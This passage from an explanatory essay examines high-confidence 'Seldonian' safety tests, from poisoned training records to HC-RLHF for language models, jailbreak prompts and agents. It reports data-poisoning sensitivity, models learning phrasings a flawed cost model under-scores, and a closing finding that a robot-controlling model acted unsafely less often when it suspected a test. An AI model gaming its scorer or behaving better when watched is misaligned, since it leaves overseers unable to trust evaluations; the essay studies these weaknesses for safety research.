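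Choosing that limit would be difficult, particularly for rare harms. A divergence of 0.01 is about what results when a group's share of the population rises from 50% to 57%, but it is also enough for a harm rate to rise from 0.1% to 0.8%. If the algorithm has to allow for every shift of that size, a policy can pass only if its harm rate in training is far below the permitted rate. If the user sets a lower divergence limit, the algorithm returns a solution more often, but the guarantee covers only smaller shifts.

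Conditions can also change over time. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) notes that later work extended the approach to changing environments, again with a candidate search followed by a safety test. Any such method has to assume that past changes help predict future ones, and a test on old records cannot cover a new disease or a new insulin.

### Records that are wrong

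The safety test also assumes that the records are accurate. If a nurse forgot to enter a harm in one of the hospital's 3,000 cases recorded as harmless, the upper bound on the harm rate should have been 0.16% instead of 0.1%, and the policy should have failed the test.

In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020, without Castro da Silva) studied the worst case, in which an attacker alters the training data. They found that a couple of Seldonian reinforcement learning methods were extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records. Importance sampling helps explain why, because it gives some records much more weight than others. Among 1,000 ordinary records, one false outcome moves the average by at most 0.001, but if that record has a weight of 357, it can move the average by 0.36.

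This matters even without an attacker. On their poster for the paper, Ozisik and Thomas list errors and missing entries, as well as malicious attacks, among the anomalies that the earlier methods assume don't occur. They also developed a more robust algorithm and tested it on a simple grid-world and a diabetes simulation, but the algorithm needs an upper limit on the number of corrupted records. A hospital might estimate that number by auditing a sample of its files, but an audit is better at finding careless mistakes than a deliberate attack.

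The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, suggested warning casual readers that a mathematical guarantee doesn't replace a field's safety requirements, and that diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight. This seems right, and not only for legal reasons. The safety test runs only once, before anyone uses the policy, but a doctor who notices that patients are doing badly can stop a policy whose guarantee was based on bad records.

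### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

Counting NSF as safe is an assumption, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* still makes by setting g(NSF) to zero. The assumption is reasonable if a tolerable policy is already in place, as in the diabetes experiment, where NSF left the doctor's ranges unchanged, but less reasonable if the current treatment is killing people and the new one would probably save some of them. Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not be viable where a decision other than NSF is necessary.

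Giguere's dissertation makes the same concession and adds that, in such cases, an algorithm built for one definition of safety may be better. The toolkit also can't train models that lack a fixed set of parameters, such as random forests, although users can compare their results with those of such models.

A user who gets NSF also doesn't learn why, which *Advanced Topics* lists as an open problem. The algorithm might need a bit more data, or the constraints might contradict each other. Collecting more records would help a hospital in the first case but not in the second.

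## Whether the approach works for large language models

The safety test can be run on a large language model even though nobody can work out from its billions of weights what it will write. A tester gives the model held-out prompts, scores its responses and computes an upper bound on the average score. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the t-test's margin is about 0.02 standard deviations of the score, however many weights the model has.

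Language models are easier to test than dosing policies in one respect. A hospital can't try a dangerous policy on patients, so it has to reweight old records, and the weights become unmanageable over long sequences. A company (the "user" in Seldonian terms) that has trained a new model can have it answer the held-out prompts in private, where the answers can't hurt anyone. But somebody still has to judge how much harm those answers would have done, and errors in those judgments make the result less reliable.

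Training a candidate that is likely to pass is the expensive part. If it fails, the company needs new prompts, which are cheap, and probably another training run.

### How High-Confidence Safe RLHF works

Thomas and several colleagues, but not Castro da Silva, applied the approach to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train a model to give responses that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

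*Safe RLHF* (2023) scores helpfulness and safety separately instead of combining them in a single score, because they conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous. Annotators pick the more helpful response and, separately, the more harmful one. Their answers train a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. The language model is then trained to maximize average reward while keeping average cost at or below zero, but there is no guarantee that average cost will stay within that limit on new prompts.

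HC-RLHF adds the guarantee. Its measure of undesirable behavior is

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where x is a prompt, y is the model's response and τ (tau) is the highest average cost the company will accept. Candidate selection is a reinforcement learning run with a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ.

K depends on δ, the size of each training batch and the number of held-out prompts. With the group's settings, including batches of 128 responses and 4,000 held-out prompts, K is about 0.5. The candidate must therefore beat the limit by about half a standard deviation in training, although the safety test requires only 0.02 standard deviations. During training, the algorithm raises the penalty on cost when the model breaks the constraint and lowers it when the model satisfies the constraint with a margin. Another penalty keeps the model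 close to its starting point, because maximizing the reward score alone tends to make responses worse.

The finished candidate then answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. The algorithm returns either the candidate or No Solution Found (NSF), depending on the result of the t-test. The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because it uses a t-test.

### Results on small models

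The group trained Qwen2-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, which have about 3 billion each. The cost model classified 98% to 99% of responses as safe for Qwen2-1.5B, 97% to 98% for Qwen2.5-3B and 99% for Llama. When both methods gave safe responses, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's response higher than Safe RLHF's 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B and 70% of the time for Llama.

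The difference was smaller when an outside model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, judged the responses. On 100 new prompts, it rated the HC-RLHF version of Llama less harmful than the Safe RLHF version 46 times and more harmful 29 times. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 49 and 33. With only 100 prompts, gaps of that size are near the limit of what chance could produce. GPT-4o-mini also rated the HC-RLHF versions more helpful, by 55 to 30 for Llama and 57 to 29 for Qwen2.5-3B.

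The group tested the guarantee itself by running HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none turned out to be unsafe. Thirty independent successes would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%, but these runs weren't fully independent because the group resampled their training sets from the same data. And because every candidate was safe, the experiment couldn't show whether the safety test catches an unsafe one.

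In a harder experiment, the group tightened τ from 0 to −12 in steps, using 72,000 training prompts and the Llama model. HC-RLHF met all five limits, whereas Safe RLHF broke the two strictest, −9 and −12. The group ran only one trial, which it acknowledges is not enough to establish a failure rate. A company using Safe RLHF could also have caught both failures by running the same held-out test on its models.

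All of these experiments ran on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, with models far smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the size of their models, but DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest model tested. The statistics work the same way at that size, but the experiments can't show how much the pessimistic training would cost or how useful the resulting model would be.

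### What the cost model measures

A pass means that the average score from C is probably below τ. Whether that makes the model safe depends on what C measures, and there are good reasons to doubt that a pass shows the model is safe.

One is that zero has no fixed meaning in HC-RLHF. The cost model learns from comparisons alone, using the formula

Pr(y₁ is more harmful than y₂) = σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)),

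where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two costs matters. If someone added 5 to every cost, C would fit the annotators' comparisons exactly as well, but a language model with an average cost of −3 would now have an average of 2 and fail at τ = 0.

Safe RLHF addresses this by also training its cost model to classify responses as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a similar setup and counts a response as safe only if its cost is at most zero. HC-RLHF drops the extra training terms, so its 97% to 99% figures depend on a safety threshold, τ, that isn't based on annotators' judgments. A company could fix this fairly easily by having people label a sample of responses and choosing τ to match their labels.

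Even with labels, a cost model can misjudge safety. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response recommends calling a locksmith, but the cost model scores it as unsafe. Harmful responses that avoid the trigger words can be scored as safe. Comparisons also outweigh the labels, because five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. A harmless response can therefore get an unsafe score if another response was even milder.

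Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on labels alone, and it agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. If it were wrong about the other 8%, it would misjudge about 320 of 4,000 responses. A confidence interval for the average score doesn't account for these errors, and an 8% error rate would be far larger than a limit such as 0.1%.

Another problem is that HC-RLHF uses the same cost model in training and in the test, although it keeps the prompts separate. If the language model learns in training that a certain phrasing gets a wrongly low cost score, that phrasing will get one in the test too. Better labels would reduce this problem but not remove it. The HC-RLHF paper describes the same effect for reward models, whose scores can rise while the real quality of the responses falls. The obvious remedy is to have people score the test responses, which seems affordable for 4,000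 responses.

### Rare and severe responses

Even with a perfect cost model, a constraint on average cost can allow dangerous responses. Suppose harmless responses score −5 and dangerous ones 15. A model that gives dangerous responses a quarter of the time has an average cost of zero, so it satisfies the constraint at τ = 0.

Yaswanth Chittepu, HC-RLHF's lead author, has since worked on this weakness. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that limits on average cost can miss rare catastrophic outputs. Their method, RAD, compares the full distribution of a model's response costs with that of a reference model, and lets the user give more weight to the worst responses.

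On Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model rated 93% of responses from Safe RLHF as safe, compared with 97% from a version of RAD that considers only the most harmful responses. The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini judged this version of RAD less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of the prompts and more harmful on 25%, with ties on the rest. RAD also has no held-out safety test. Its constraint adds up improvements over the reference model and ignores any deterioration, so in principle a model can satisfy the constraint even if some of its worst responses get worse.

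A simpler answer within the Seldonian framework is to choose a different g. A company could limit the share of responses that human reviewers call dangerous. As with the dosing policy, about 3,000 responses with none called dangerous would show that the rate is below 0.1%. A language model can write that many in an afternoon, so the work is mostly in reviewing them. But 0.1% is a weak standard for a popular product. An assistant that answers ten million questions a day could meet it while giving nearly 10,000 dangerous answers. To show that the rate is below one in a million, reviewers would have to read about three million responses.

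### Prompts chosen by an attacker

HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that people will use the model on the same mix of prompts as in training. The group acknowledges that this may not last, since harmful requests might become more common and users might rephrase them to evade detection. This kind of distribution shift is especially bad because someone trying to get past the model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") looks for exactly the prompts on which it fails. An attacker can also keep trying. If a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, trying it 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of getting at least one.

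*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that tests one prompt at a time. It explores the model's possible responses token by token, following the most promising branches, and computes a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. A high lower bound proves that the model is unsafe on that prompt, but a low one doesn't prove that it is safe, because the search may have missed harmful responses. The Seldonian test computes an upper bound, which can show that a model is safe enough on average but can't show that it is safe on any particular prompt. A company could sensibly use both methods, though both need a reliable way to recognize harm.

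### Restricting a model instead of certifying it

The HC-RLHF group suggests that the company might go back to its base model when a candidate fails the safety test, but the base model may not be safe either. In RAD's experiments, the cost model rated only 55% of the starting model's responses as safe.

*Conformal Policy Control*, from March 2026, offers a way to use a new model that would be unsafe on its own. In this method, which uses rejection sampling, the new model generates a response, and the system compares the probabilities that the new model and an older, safe one would give it. The system accepts the response if the new model's probability is at most β (beta) times the old one's. Otherwise, it accepts the response only some of the time, and the new model tries again after a rejection. With β = 2, a response that the new model gives 40% of the time and the old one 10% has a 50%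 chance of being accepted each time the new model generates it.

To set β, the method starts close to the old model's behavior and gradually moves away from it until the risk estimated from the old model's reweighted records would exceed the user's limit. A user can change the limit later without retraining either model.

As the paper points out, Seldonian algorithms certify only their own solutions. An auditor could still run the safety test on another company's model by treating it as the candidate, but couldn't repair a model that failed. *Conformal Policy Control* can repair such a model, but its guarantee is weaker. It controls the expected risk, averaged over the calibration data the user might have drawn, so a user with unlucky data can end up with a model whose risk is well over the limit.

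There is also less evidence that it works for large models than there is for HC-RLHF. The language model the researchers restricted had 14 million parameters and wrote sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing biological molecules. The restriction let the user control the share of sequences that broke the rules, which rose to over 80% without it. Long responses would be much harder. If the new model is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each of 500 tokens, it is about 5 × 10²⁰ times as likely to write the whole response. A system with a modest β would almost never accept that response, and would mostly behave like the old model.

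Retraining a model for each new use or safety requirement is expensive, so *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating several responses and choosing among them. The system picks the response with the highest r − λC, and uses a small set of prompts to find the λ (lambda) that keeps the average cost C within the limit. In their tests, the results were close to those of retraining. The method has no Seldonian confidence level, but a company could treat the model and the selection step as one candidate and run the safety test on it. This would avoid most of the training that makes HC-RLHF expensive.

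### Agents

HC-RLHF treats a whole response as a single decision. An agent that writes software or books travel makes many decisions, and steps that each look harmless can together cause harm. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, a task with 100 steps has almost a 10% chance. A company could instead define g over whole tasks and test the agent on several thousand of them in a simulation. The simulation would have to resemble the agent's real surroundings, including the other agents it might meet.

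*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* applies the approach to agents working with unfamiliar teammates. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues found that the 2019 reinforcement learning algorithm couldn't scale to large problems with several agents, because importance sampling needs too much data. They reduced the noise by estimating how the environment works and which of several known types each teammate belongs to.

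In a two-player version of blackjack, their algorithm needed about 5,000 recorded games before it returned any policies. In a food-gathering game with about 31,000 combinations of situation and action, it returned a policy about 75% of the time when given 10,000 games and using the t-test, and none of those policies was unreliable. A language model has more than 31,000 options for its next token alone. The algorithm also needs a list of candidate policies and assumes that the teammates won't change their behavior. The researchers tried neural networks for the step that limits the algorithm's scale, but got poor results.

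Simulated tests may also make the agent look safer than it is. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the other hazardous episodes.
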